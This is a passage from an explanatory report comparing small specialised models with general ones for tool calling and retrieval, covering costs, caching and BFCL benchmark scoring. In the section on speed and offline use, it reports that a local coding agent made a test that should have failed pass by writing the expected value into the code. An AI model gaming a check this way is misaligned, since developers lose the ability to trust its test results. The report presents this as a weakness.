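# Small specialised models for tool calling and retrieval: how they are tested against general models

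## What are tool calling and retrieval, and what is a small specialised model?

Tool calling is how a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text, gets other software to do something. The model generates a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments, and the surrounding software runs that function. Retrieval is finding the few documents, files or passages relevant to a question in a collection too large for a model to read at once. AI agents, systems that call a language model repeatedly until a task is complete, depend on both. Many agents use one large model for all their work, but companies and research groups now also train or assign much smaller models for tool calling and retrieval, mainly to save money and time.

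The terms "tool calling", "tool use" and "function calling" mean the same thing. *Tool calling* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to two research papers. ReAct (October 2022) had models alternate between reasoning steps and actions such as searching Wikipedia, and Toolformer (February 2023) trained a model to insert calls to a calculator or a search engine into its own text. OpenAI turned the idea into a product in June 2023 and used JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for describing the structure of data, to describe functions to a model. This became the common format.

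### One request through the agent loop

Suppose a user types "dim the living room to 30" into a home-control app. The example comes from the model card of a very small tool-calling model, Cactus Compute's *Needle 2*. Before any request arrives, the developer writes a schema for each tool: its name, a description in plain language, and the arguments it accepts. The schema for the lights has the name `set_lights` and three arguments, which are the room (text), whether the light is on (true or false) and the brightness (a whole number from 0 to 100). The room and the on/off value are compulsory and the brightness is optional. The app puts the schemas and the user's sentence into the model's context, meaning all the text the model receives as input, and the model generates a call:

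```json
{"name": "set_lights", "arguments": {"room": "living room", "on": true, "brightness": 30}}
```

At this point the lamp has not changed, because the model has only written a call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. The harness, which is the software around the model, reads the function name and arguments from the call, runs the function and adds the result to the context. It then runs the model again on the whole record so far, which consists of the schemas, the user's request, the call and the result. The model either writes an answer for the user or generates another call, and the harness repeats these steps until the output contains no more calls.

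Some tasks need several rounds because one call depends on the result of another. To message a friend, Needle 2 first calls a contact search, which returns an identifier, and then passes that identifier to the messaging function. An agent on a longer task may repeat the loop dozens of times.

A model's information about a tool comes mostly from the text of its schema, so a vague description leads to bad calls. Schemas also take up space in the context on every request, and OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, says the company bills them as input tokens (tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write). The guide suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

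Models sometimes produce calls that do not fit the schema, for example with a missing argument or a word where a number belongs. Developers can prevent this by constraining generation so that the model can only produce characters that the schema permits at each step. Rijo reports OpenAI's own figures, in which a 2024 model with this constraint scored 100% on a test of schema-following, against less than 40% for the company's first function-calling model. A call that fits the schema can still be wrong, for example by dimming the bedroom lights when the user meant another room. It can also be inappropriate because no available tool fits the request. The correct output is then no call, which Needle 2 expresses as an empty list.

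### Three ways to retrieve

The simplest way to search a collection is to match words. The standard method is BM25 (short for Best Matching 25), which scores a document by how many of the query's words occur in it and gives more weight to rare words. In its usual form, each query word *w* that occurs *f* times in a document adds

rarity(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

to the document's score. Here *L* is the document's length divided by the average length, and *k* and *b* are constants that the developer sets. The fraction grows more and more slowly as *f* rises, so repeating a word twenty times earns little, and long documents get less credit for each match. BM25 needs no training and works on any collection. It is good at finding exact strings such as a function name or an error code. It is bad at synonyms: "dim the lamps" has no useful word in common with "set the brightness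 of a light".

Embedding search, also called dense retrieval, handles synonyms. It uses a neural network called an encoder, which is trained to turn texts into vectors (lists of numbers) so that texts with related meanings have vectors close together. The system computes the vectors for the collection in advance. When a query arrives, the system computes the query's vector and returns the documents whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The encoder may do poorly on material unlike its training data. *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* (Zhou, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which general-purpose encoders transferred poorly to descriptions of tools.

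Both methods rank documents by their resemblance to the query, but the document needed sometimes doesn't resemble it. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics problem, which may look nothing like the theorem that solves it. Compound requests cause a different difficulty. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a user wants a flight to New York and a hotel there, the words of one request interfere with the search for the other.

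A search agent tries to get round these limits by putting a retriever inside the agent loop. The model issues a query, reads the results and searches again until it can return the relevant passages or files. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, gave a model three tools for this. One takes a query and a number *k* and returns the *k* closest documents by embedding. Another returns nothing and gives the model room to reason. The last submits a ranked list and ends the search. The model's starting context included the results of an ordinary search on the original question, so it could see what sort of documents the collection held. It then rephrased queries that had failed, split compound questions and followed up on what it had found.

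With Claude Opus 4.5 and the same embeddings, this raised ranking quality on a 100-point scale from 64.4 to 69.2 for a set of business documents, and from 38.3 to 50.8 for questions chosen because they need reasoning. The gain was larger on the reasoning questions, as one would expect, because resemblance handles them badly. But the time per query on the business documents rose from 0.67 seconds to 107 seconds, averaged over two models, and each query used about 764,000 input tokens. Most of that time and token use comes from running a large model many times, which raises the question of whether a smaller model could control the retriever.

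In software development, search agents often use ordinary programming tools such as `grep`, which finds lines containing a given string, instead of embeddings. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that the company Cognition trained to search code this way. Each model can run up to eight searches at once. It has at most four turns and uses the last to return a list of files and line numbers.

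Retrieval can also select tools when there are too many to list. Some public collections hold more than ten thousand, according to Zhou and colleagues, and their schemas would not fit in any context. Needle 2 does tool retrieval on a small scale whenever a developer declares more than five tools. It embeds the request and keeps the five closest schemas. The model cannot call the other tools on that turn, so if retrieval leaves out the tool it needs, the result is a tool-calling error.

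### Size and training

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numerical values learned in training that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. There is no agreed cutoff for a small model. Roughly 10 billion parameters is reasonable, though some studies include models of up to about 35 billion that still run on a single machine.

A mixture-of-experts model has two parameter counts, total and active. It contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The active parameters are the ones used to process a given token. Makers often put both counts in the model's name. In Liquid AI's LFM2.5-8B-A1B, "8B" means 8 billion total parameters and "A1B" means 1 billion active ones, both rounded. The amount of computation per token depends on the active count, but memory use depends on the total, because the next token may need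 any of the experts.

Quantisation reduces memory by storing each parameter less precisely. Developers commonly release models with 16 bits per parameter. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 values, usually scaled by a factor shared across a block of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs about 4 gigabytes instead of 16. The rounding can make a model perform worse, and small models have less spare capacity to absorb the errors.

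As for training, three methods recur:

- Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on additional data, commonly examples of a task paired with the desired output.
- Distillation, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define it, trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a more powerful "teacher".
- Reinforcement learning has the model attempt a task, scores the attempt, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

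*Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes fine-tuning from distillation by their effect on running costs. Fine-tuning leaves a model the same size, while distillation moves its behaviour into a smaller one. With language models, the two often overlap. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on worked examples from Llama-4-Maverick, which has 402 billion. This was also distillation, because the examples came from a larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model scored 1 for choosing exactly the right tool and 0 otherwise. The order matters because a small model that hasn't been fine-tuned seldom completes the procedure, so it would rarely earn a score it could learn from.

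### Three things that pass for a "small model"

A small general model is meant for any task. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* is a current example, with 2.69 billion parameters and support for 16 languages. The company describes it as general-purpose, although it recommends the model for tool use and data extraction and advises against it for agentic coding and for tasks that need a lot of knowledge. A developer may well use such a model only to choose tools, but it is still a general model because its parameters have not changed.

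A small specialised model has had extra training for one narrow job. Liquid AI also makes one, *LFM2-1.2B-Tool*, which has 1.2 billion parameters. The general model always writes out some reasoning before it answers, but the tool-calling model skips this step because Liquid AI judged that users would not put up with the wait. SWE-grep is also specialised, but Cognition's announcement gives no parameter count, so its size is unclear.

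Needle 2 is near the bottom of the range, with 45 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the size of LFM2.5-2.6B. The release page for Cactus Compute's *Needle 2* gives a file size of 14 megabytes and a working memory of 28 megabytes, small enough for a cheap phone or some microcontrollers. The maker of the Pebble smart ring runs the model in its app to carry out spoken requests. To make the model this small, Cactus Compute stores most parameters at about 2 bits. It trained the model at that precision from the start because small models tend to break if their parameters are rounded after training. Needle 2 turns every task into a function call and includes a confidence score with each response, so that a developer can pass doubtful requests to a larger model.

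Cactus Compute argues that so few parameters are enough because the job requires no knowledge of the world, since the functions are in the schemas and the values are in the user's sentence. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, offers some experimental support. The study removed the feed-forward layers from small language models. These layers normally hold about two thirds of the parameters outside the embedding tables, and earlier research treats them as the place where a model stores facts. The study used the freed parameters for more attention layers, which move information around within the context. At 24 million parameters, the altered model's overall prediction error was only 0.27% higher than a standard model's. On science questions that came with a supporting passage, it answered 74% correctly, against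 66% for the standard model. It was worse at predicting text where the context offered little help.

That fits the company's argument, but the experiment did not test tool calling, and Needle 2 has a different design. It keeps stored knowledge in separate tables and replaces the feed-forward layers with a component that takes less compute.

Cheap hosted models from large laboratories are a separate category. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026 and calls it its most capable small model, with intended uses that include summarisation, classification and customer support (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Claude Haiku 5.5, Cutting The Cost Of Its Smallest Model*). For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, it costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). Above that length,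 the price is five times higher. "Small" here describes the model's place in a product range. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, and customers cannot download the model to run on their own machines. A test in which Haiku does well therefore shows what a low-priced model can do, but is little evidence of what a model with 3 or 8 billion parameters can do.

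## Why give routine agent work to a smaller model?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that small models should handle most language-model calls in agents, and that developers should keep large models for the exceptions. A survey from October 2025, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, takes the same position. The first is a position paper published by NVIDIA, and it offers arguments and estimates but no new experiments. Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025 that covered most models below 10 billion parameters.

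### The argument

Belcak and colleagues start from the idea that an agent uses a narrow part of a model's abilities. A developer takes a model that can converse about almost anything, then writes long prompts to confine it to a few jobs, such as picking a tool or summarising one kind of document. The output often goes to software that expects a fixed format. A general model has learned many formats and will occasionally use the wrong one, so Belcak and colleagues would rather train a small model on the single format the agent needs. This point about formats is weaker than the rest, because constrained generation can make a model of any size follow a schema.

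The paper then argues that small models are already good enough for these jobs, citing benchmark results for seven model families. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched 30-billion-parameter models on commonsense reasoning and code generation and ran about 15 times faster. Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at tool calling. Some comparisons are between a new small model and an older large one. For example, SmolLM2, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. These results are decent evidence that small models can now do much of what large ones did in 2023. Whether a small model is good enough for a particular agent depends on the agent's tasks, which general benchmarks mostly don't cover.

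Belcak and colleagues cite estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours, so a developer can add or fix a behaviour overnight. An agent's software can also use a different model at each call site, so a developer can replace the model at one site without changing the others. Each call leaves a record of its prompt and output, which the developer can use to train the replacement.

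Belcak and colleagues estimate that a small model could take over 60% of calls in MetaGPT, an agent system that imitates a software company; 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows; and 70% in Cradle, which operates ordinary programs through screenshots and simulated input. They based these estimates on the kinds of call each agent makes and report no trial with a small model in place. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) reports such a trial on a deployed home-automation system, with a 28% saving in spending on hosted models and no loss in task success.

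### Converting an existing agent

Belcak and colleagues give a procedure for replacing the large model in an agent that is already running:

1. Log every call except those that talk directly to a user. Record the prompt, the output and the contents of any tool calls, and store them encrypted and anonymised.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples, which they consider enough to fine-tune a small model, and remove or mask personal, medical and other sensitive data.
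3. Group similar calls automatically to find the jobs that recur, such as recognising a user's intent or extracting data.
4. Choose one or more candidate models for each job according to their abilities, benchmark scores, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each candidate on the data for its job. This may include distillation from the large model.
6. Retrain the small models, and the router that assigns requests to them, as usage changes.

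The list has no separate step for comparing the new model with the old one before the switch. This matters because most of the training examples are the large model's outputs, including its mistakes. Developers can filter out some of the mistakes by keeping only calls from successful workflows, as Belcak and colleagues suggest elsewhere, but a workflow can succeed despite a bad call.

### Objections and replies

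The objection Belcak and colleagues hear most often is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation on any language task, however narrow. Scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's size and its performance, support this. So does a hypothesis that large models have a "semantic hub" for relating meanings across languages and kinds of input, which small models are too small to hold. Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling studies leave out fine-tuning for the task and keep the architecture fixed, although small models may do better with a different one. A small model can also do more reasoning before it answers for the same amount of compute. They expect agents to divide problems into subtasks so simple that the abstract understanding a hub provides would add little. Much of their case rests on that expectation, which is plausible for filling in the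 arguments of a call but less so for deciding which of several conflicting documents to trust.

Belcak and colleagues take a second objection, about economies of scale, more seriously. A provider of one large general model pools requests from many customers and keeps its hardware busy. A specialised model with a single owner may sit idle for much of the day, and the owner also has to pay people to run it. Belcak and colleagues answer that scheduling software is improving and set-up costs are falling, but they concede that the question is open and the answer varies from case to case.

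Advocates of small models grant that large models have a head start and that the industry may never switch away from them. Investment in the data centres that host large models reached $57 billion in 2024, about ten times the size of the market for serving them. Small models get less publicity, and their developers tend to tune them for general benchmarks instead of agent work.

The paper's introduction invites critiques, and NVIDIA has published one, a letter Alexei Novikov wrote in July 2025. Novikov was sympathetic but pointed to a rival view that a single large reasoning model could replace carefully arranged agent workflows, which would leave few routine calls to hand to a smaller model. The reply was that some people do hold this view, and that small models can also use reasoning within specialised tasks.

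### How the bill grows

An agent's bill is mostly for reading, because the harness sends the model the whole record again at every step. Suppose the starting prompt, with its schemas, has *p* tokens, and each step adds *d* tokens of calls and results. Step 1 reads *p* tokens, step 2 reads *p* + *d*, and step *k* reads *p* + (*k* − 1)*d*. Over *n* steps the total is

*np* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. For a starting prompt of 10,000 tokens, 2,000 tokens per step and 100 steps, the first term is 1 million and the second is 9.9 million. The model reads 10.9 million input tokens in total, although the record is 208,000 tokens long at the last step.

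Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company's mid-range model, at $2 per million input tokens, so the run's input costs $21.80 without caching. Prompt caching reduces this because the provider stores its processing of the unchanged part of the prompt and charges less when the next call reuses it. Writing to a five-minute cache costs $2.50 per million tokens, and reading from it costs $0.10 per million. The 208,000 new tokens then cost $0.52 and the 10.69 million repeated ones $1.07, for a total of $1.59. Output costs $10 per million tokens, so 300 tokens per step would add $0.30.

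That is a 93% reduction in input costs in the ideal case where every repeated token comes from the cache. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured total savings of 41% to 80% on long agent tasks with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Reading also accounts for most of the cost in real runs. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight large models on 500 software problems, four times each. A coding agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code, and input tokens accounted for most of the cost even with caching. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase of the work. About 30% of the steps went on searching code, inspecting files and tracing the causes of bugs, much of which a search agent could take over. Expensive runs were no more successful than mid-priced runs on the same problem,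 and they contained more repeated views and edits of the same files.

### Handing the reading to a subagent

Using subagents reduces the total because what they read stays out of the lead model's context. Suppose ten subagents take ten steps each in place of the hundred steps above. Each starts with its own 10,000-token prompt, adds 2,000 tokens per step and returns a 1,000-token report. Each subagent reads 190,000 tokens in total. The lead model takes eleven steps, ten to hand out the jobs and one to finish, and reads 165,000 tokens. The lead model and all ten subagents together read 2.07 million tokens, about a fifth of the original total, because ten short contexts have replaced one long one.

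The table prices the input tokens at Anthropic's rates for Sonnet 5.5 and for its cheapest model, Haiku 5.5.

| Arrangement | Input tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 alone | 10.9 million | $21.80 | $1.59 |
| Haiku 5.5 alone | 10.9 million | $4.44 | $0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 subagents | 2.07 million | $4.13 | $0.93 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with Haiku 5.5 subagents | 2.07 million | $0.52 | $0.12 |

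Splitting the record saves money even if the same model does everything. Without caching, the split accounts for most of the drop from $21.80 to $0.52. With caching, long records add much less to the cost, and the cheaper model accounts for more of the saving than the split does. A study that ignores caching can therefore greatly overstate how much money delegation would save.

The calculation holds only if the work divides cleanly, the subagents need no extra steps, and the lead model can rely on their reports. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, warns of a "verification tax": if the expensive model has to read everything the cheaper one read to check its work, it processes the same tokens that delegation was meant to spare it. For software work, Mane recommends having the reviewer read the change and its specification, which are much shorter than the session that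 produced the change.

### What the 2026 price cut changes

Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth as much as the previous model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and half as much for longer ones. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* confirms the prices that reporters gave in October 2026, which are $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for shorter prompts, and $0.50 and $2.50 for longer ones. Haiku 4.5 cost $1 and $5, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*.

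The saving on a given text is a little smaller because Haiku 5.5 divides text into more tokens. Willison measured about 25% more on one long prompt, and Anthropic's developer documentation, *Claude Haiku 5.5*, gives an increase of roughly 30%. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*, reports that about 90% of requests to the older model were short enough for the lower rate. Anthropic quotes an average saving of 75% after counting the extra tokens.

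The price cut strengthens the case for sending routine calls to a cheap hosted model. Haiku 4.5 cost a third as much per input token as Sonnet 4, while Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5. But the cut weakens the financial case for running a small model of one's own. Suppose a company sends a billion input tokens a month to Haiku 4.5 in short prompts, for $1,000. Its own model would save money if hardware and staff cost less than $1,000 a month. The same text costs about $130 on Haiku 5.5, so hardware and staff now have to cost less than $130. Savings estimates based on the 2025 price are nearly eight times too high, even before subtracting those costs. The price cut also supports the economies-of-scale objection, which Belcak and colleagues had left open.

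On long tasks, list prices can overstate the saving from a smaller model. Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5 per input token, but about a third as much in the cached hundred-step run ($0.52 against $1.59). From step 47 the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and Anthropic charges five times as much for the whole Haiku prompt, including the cached part. Sonnet also gets a larger discount on cache reads, 95% against 90%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna has the same starting price as Haiku, but Willison notes that its price rises only above 272,000 tokens, a length the hundred-step run never reaches, and then only to $0.20 for input and $0.75 for output. Short subagent runs avoid the surcharge on either model.

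### Counting failed attempts

Price per token also doesn't account for failed tasks. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (Siraj and Barbati, 2026) compares models by energy, money or time per completed task. Suppose a small model gets each step right 95% of the time and a large one 99%, and a task succeeds only if every step does. On a 20-step task, the small model succeeds in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰) and the large one in 82%. If failed tasks restart from the beginning, the small model needs about 2.8 attempts per success and the large one 1.2. A tenfold advantage in energy per call then shrinks to about fourfold per completed task.

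If both models take the same number of steps and use a constant amount of energy at each, their energy per completed task is equal at

*n* = ln(*c*₂/*c*₁) / ln(*q*₂/*q*₁)

steps, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the small and large models' energy use per step and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are their success rates per step. In the example this is about 56 steps, and on longer tasks the large model uses less.

Siraj and Barbati tested their predictions with 15 downloadable models on two artificial agent tasks and measured GPU energy use. On 20-step tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters needed 10% as much energy per success as one with 27 billion. On 100-step tasks, a model with 1.7 billion parameters needed nearly four times the energy of one with 8 billion. The predicted task length at which one model becomes more energy-efficient than another fell within the observed range in 72 of 88 cases.

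The experiment is small, and real agents can sometimes notice a mistake and correct it without starting over. In other cases they cannot retry, because they have already sent a message or changed a record. Still, the results contradict the claim by Belcak and colleagues that small models are "necessarily" more economical for the vast majority of agent calls. They are more economical on short tasks or where they are nearly as reliable as the large model. On a ten-step job, the small model in the example keeps a 6.6-fold advantage, so delegating short subtasks to small models also helps.

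### Speed, privacy and offline use

Each step in an agent loop usually has to wait for the one before it, so delays in each call add up over a task. The software company Asana tested Haiku 5.5 in its own agent before release. Riley reports that tasks finished more than 30% sooner than with the model Asana was using, and that each turn ran up to 2.5 times faster. Riley doesn't name the other model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from model size.

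Privacy is harder to quantify. Novikov wrote in the letter to NVIDIA that many financial institutions cannot send data to an outside provider's model because of personal data and bank secrecy. The price of Haiku doesn't matter to these institutions. Siraj and Barbati similarly exclude any model that breaks a data-protection rule before they compare costs. A company that runs a small model on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to an outside provider.

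Mane reports that a 27-billion-parameter model on a desktop machine came close to a frontier model at making code changes that Mane had already specified. Its speed varied about tenfold across three serving software set-ups on the same machine. It was bad at checking its own work. On a task where the test should have failed, the agent made it pass in 10 of 13 configurations by writing the expected value into the code. Hosted models did the planning and review, so only the coding steps could have run offline.

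### When general models improve

Specialised components may also go out of date. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents for a model to use in its answer. Arye (2026), in *RAG Complexity Is a Bet Against the Model*, argues that each part a developer adds to such a system is a bet that the general model will stay weak at something. A new model without that weakness may arrive within months, but the developer still has to maintain the part.

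Arye tested this by giving Claude Haiku a single search tool over one database table, which had a BM25 index and an embedding index. On 500 questions that each required several facts from Wikipedia, it answered 56% correctly, against 43% for the best of the more elaborate published systems. Five attempted improvements, including prompts to split up the question, all lowered the score. The published systems ran on a different model, Qwen-Plus, so the higher score could come from the simpler design, a better model or both. Arye's employer also sells the database. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of searches that require reasoning, Arye's set-up was the only entry without a fine-tuned retriever. It ranked third, behind two systems that had one, even though Arye used Anthropic's much more expensive Opus for most of that test.

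Cheap general models have improved quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than 4.5*, lists Anthropic's own scores for the two models, which were released a year apart. The score rose from 15.7% to 72.4% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a real computer, and from 0% to 39.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of professional work at the command line. A team that chose a fine-tuned small model in 2025 because it beat Haiku 4.5 would have to repeat the comparison with Haiku 5.5, which is much stronger and costs a tenth as much.

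The size of this burden depends on what the team has to redo. The team can reuse the logged calls from the conversion procedure to train or test the next small model, and the fine-tuning itself is cheap, but testing and running each new version takes continuing work. The objection is weakest where a hosted model is not an option, such as on a phone without a connection or in a bank that cannot let its data leave its own systems. In those settings, a specialised model only has to perform as well as other models that can run locally.

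## How are tool calls and searches scored?

Tool calls are fairly easy to score because each call is a short piece of structured text that a program can compare with a correct one. Searches are harder to score because the list of files a model returns can be partly right.

The best-known test of tool calling is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the University of California, Berkeley. To build it, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) combined expert-written and user-contributed functions in several programming languages. They found that the best models did well on single calls but still had trouble with memory and long tasks.

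### Comparing one call with the correct one

Each BFCL item has a user's request, one or more schemas and an answer key. The documentation page for Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test in a UK government library, gives an example. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The only function on offer takes the number of trials *n*, the number of successes *k* and the probability of success *p*. The correct call is:

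```
calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)
```

BFCL parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which represents code by its structure, because a character-by-character comparison would reject correct calls that differ only in spacing or argument order. The tree for this call contains the function's name and three arguments with their values.

The scorer compares the function name first and fails the item if it differs, then compares the arguments. *UniACE* (2026), which restates BFCL's rules as instructions for a language-model judge, adds that the order of calls doesn't matter when a request needs several, but that repeating a single action is an error. There is no partial credit, so a model that wrongly writes *k* = 6 scores 0 even if the rest of the call is right.

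This comparison takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But it doesn't run the function, so a call that would work but is missing from the answer key counts as wrong. Earlier versions of BFCL also ran some calls, including this one, and compared the results.

### Checking the state after several turns

A longer task can have many correct solutions. If a user wants last year's reports in a new folder, an agent can move them one at a time or all together. BFCL's multi-turn tasks take place in simulated systems, which LLM Stats' *BFCL-v3* lists as file management, vehicle control, travel booking and share trading. At the end of each turn, the scorer compares the state of the simulated system with the state it should be in. EvalScope, a library for running benchmarks, calls this state-based evaluation. Two sequences of calls can both pass if they leave the same files in the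 same places. Looking something up doesn't change the state, so the scorer also checks which calls the agent made.

Some of these tasks leave out a function or a value that the model needs, and the model should detect the omission instead of guessing. Others put the relevant information in a very long context.

Even with state checks, the multi-turn scorer in BFCL's fourth version rejects some functionally correct outputs, according to *Forethought* (2026). In some cases the model reached the right state by a different route, and in others it did some preparation that the reference solution had skipped. Three annotators spent about 89 hours reviewing failed cases, and they still counted any unrequested action with real side effects as an error. The paper doesn't report how many results they changed for each system or state that the annotators were independent of its developers, so the size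 of the problem is unclear.

### Testing abstention

BFCL tests abstention by giving the model a request that none of the available functions can handle, such as a question about the weather when the only function controls the lights. The model passes if it makes no call. According to EvalScope, 1,124 of the 5,106 items in the current version of BFCL are of this kind.

A model that never called a tool would get every abstention test right, because these requests don't need a call. *Agent-Reflex* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this. Simulator-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 87.3% on abstention, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 86.6%. But it got fewer than half of the single calls right and only 4.1% of the multi-turn tasks. An abstention score therefore means little without the score on requests that do need a call.

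*PluginEval* (2026) counts missed tools, wrong arguments and unwanted calls separately. Two models with the same average score can differ a lot on these counts, and a developer may care much more about one kind of error than another. The paper also distinguishes requests where any tool call would be wrong from requests where one particular tool would be wrong. In a home-control app, "Is the hall light on?" is the second kind of request, because the model may need to check the light's status but should not call the function that switches lights.

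### Weights, versions and top scores

The first version of BFCL tested single calls. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the leaderboard, added requests from real users in August 2024 (V2), multi-turn tasks in September 2024 (V3), and web search and memory in July 2025 (V4). V4 is still the latest version listed in the March 2026 release of the project's software, Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. EvalScope gives the formula for its overall score:

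overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × abstention

The agentic part covers web search and memory. The "live" and "non-live" parts both test single-turn calls, using items from users in the live part and from experts in the non-live part. V4 also tests whether a model can handle different formats, but this doesn't affect the overall score.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest V4 score that Dong and colleagues report, at 73.2, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 72.5 and GPT-5.2 at 62.9. All three models date from 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well score higher. LLM Stats lists GLM-4.5 at 77.8%, but that score is for V3, which had no agentic part, so it is not comparable with the V4 scores.

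The weights matter a lot when one of the models is small. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Qwen3-8B, a general model with 8 billion parameters, using figures from Dong and colleagues. The last column shows the difference between their scores on each part, multiplied by that part's weight.

| Part of V4 | Weight | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
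| Agentic | 40% | 73.0 | 12.3 | 24.3 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | 61.4 | 35.4 | 7.8 |
| Live | 10% | 81.1 | 80.9 | 0.0 |
| Non-live | 10% | 88.7 | 90.2 | −0.2 |
| Abstention | 10% | 86.6 | 77.2 | 0.9 |
| Overall | | 73.2 | 40.4 | 32.8 |

The small model is as good as the large one at single calls, and nearly all of the gap comes from longer tasks. A claim that a small model "matches a frontier model on BFCL" can therefore be badly wrong for the whole benchmark even if it is true for the single-turn parts.

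Some studies run only part of the test. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) gives V4 results for 309 items, all single-turn, while *Notation Matters* (2026) uses only the non-live and multi-turn parts. Gorilla's software counts any part that wasn't run as 0 in the overall score, so an incomplete run can make a model look much worse than it is.

### What a BFCL ranking shows

The technology company Infosys trained Mify-Coder, a model with 2.5 billion parameters, for programming and function calling. Its paper, *State-of-the-Art Small Language Coder Model* (2025), compares the model with seven others on BFCL-v2, which has only single-turn requests.

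| Model | Parameters | BFCL-v2 | Origin of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 77.30% | Published report |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 76.63% | Infosys |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not public | 74.30% | Infosys |
| GPT-4o | Not public | 71.70% | Infosys |
| Mistral Large | 123 billion | 71.12% | Infosys |
| Mify-Coder | 2.5 billion | 55.14% | Infosys |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 33 billion | 45.40% | Published report |
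| OLMo-3-7B | 7 billion | 12.03% | Infosys |

Mify-Coder beat two larger models in the table, which is good evidence that size alone doesn't determine the score. But it scored 19 points below Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 22 below Llama-3.3-70B, so the paper's description of its performance as "competitive" is generous.

The order of the top models is less informative. Llama's three-point lead doesn't show that it is better at calling tools, because Infosys ran Claude but took Llama's score from a published report, and the prompts and settings may have differed. BFCL-v2 also leaves out the long tasks on which Claude was far ahead of Qwen3-8B in V4. An average over many items doesn't show whether a model would succeed every time on the same item.

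OLMo's 12% is suspiciously low. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (Chen, Chen and Kong, 2026) reports 26% for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, in a different set-up with 300 items from BFCL-v2. The study suggests that OLMo's score may be low because of how calls are labelled. If a model chooses the right function and arguments but labels them `function_name` and `parameters`, a scorer that accepts only `name` and `arguments` marks the whole call wrong.

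Local tests measured the effect of output format by adding a short instruction to the prompt that specified the format and gave no advice on choosing tools. Llama-3.1-70B gained 65 percentage points and Qwen3-8B rose from 58.0% to 79.3%, but Qwen3-32B fell by 8 points, so the effect depends on the model. These were not official leaderboard runs, but they show that a very low score can have little to do with choosing the right tool. They don't prove that OLMo had a format problem. Mify-Coder had an advantage here because Infosys had trained it on calls in one standard JSON format.

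### Precision, recall, F1 and nDCG

Suppose five files in a code base are relevant to a bug. A search agent returns four files, and three of them are relevant.

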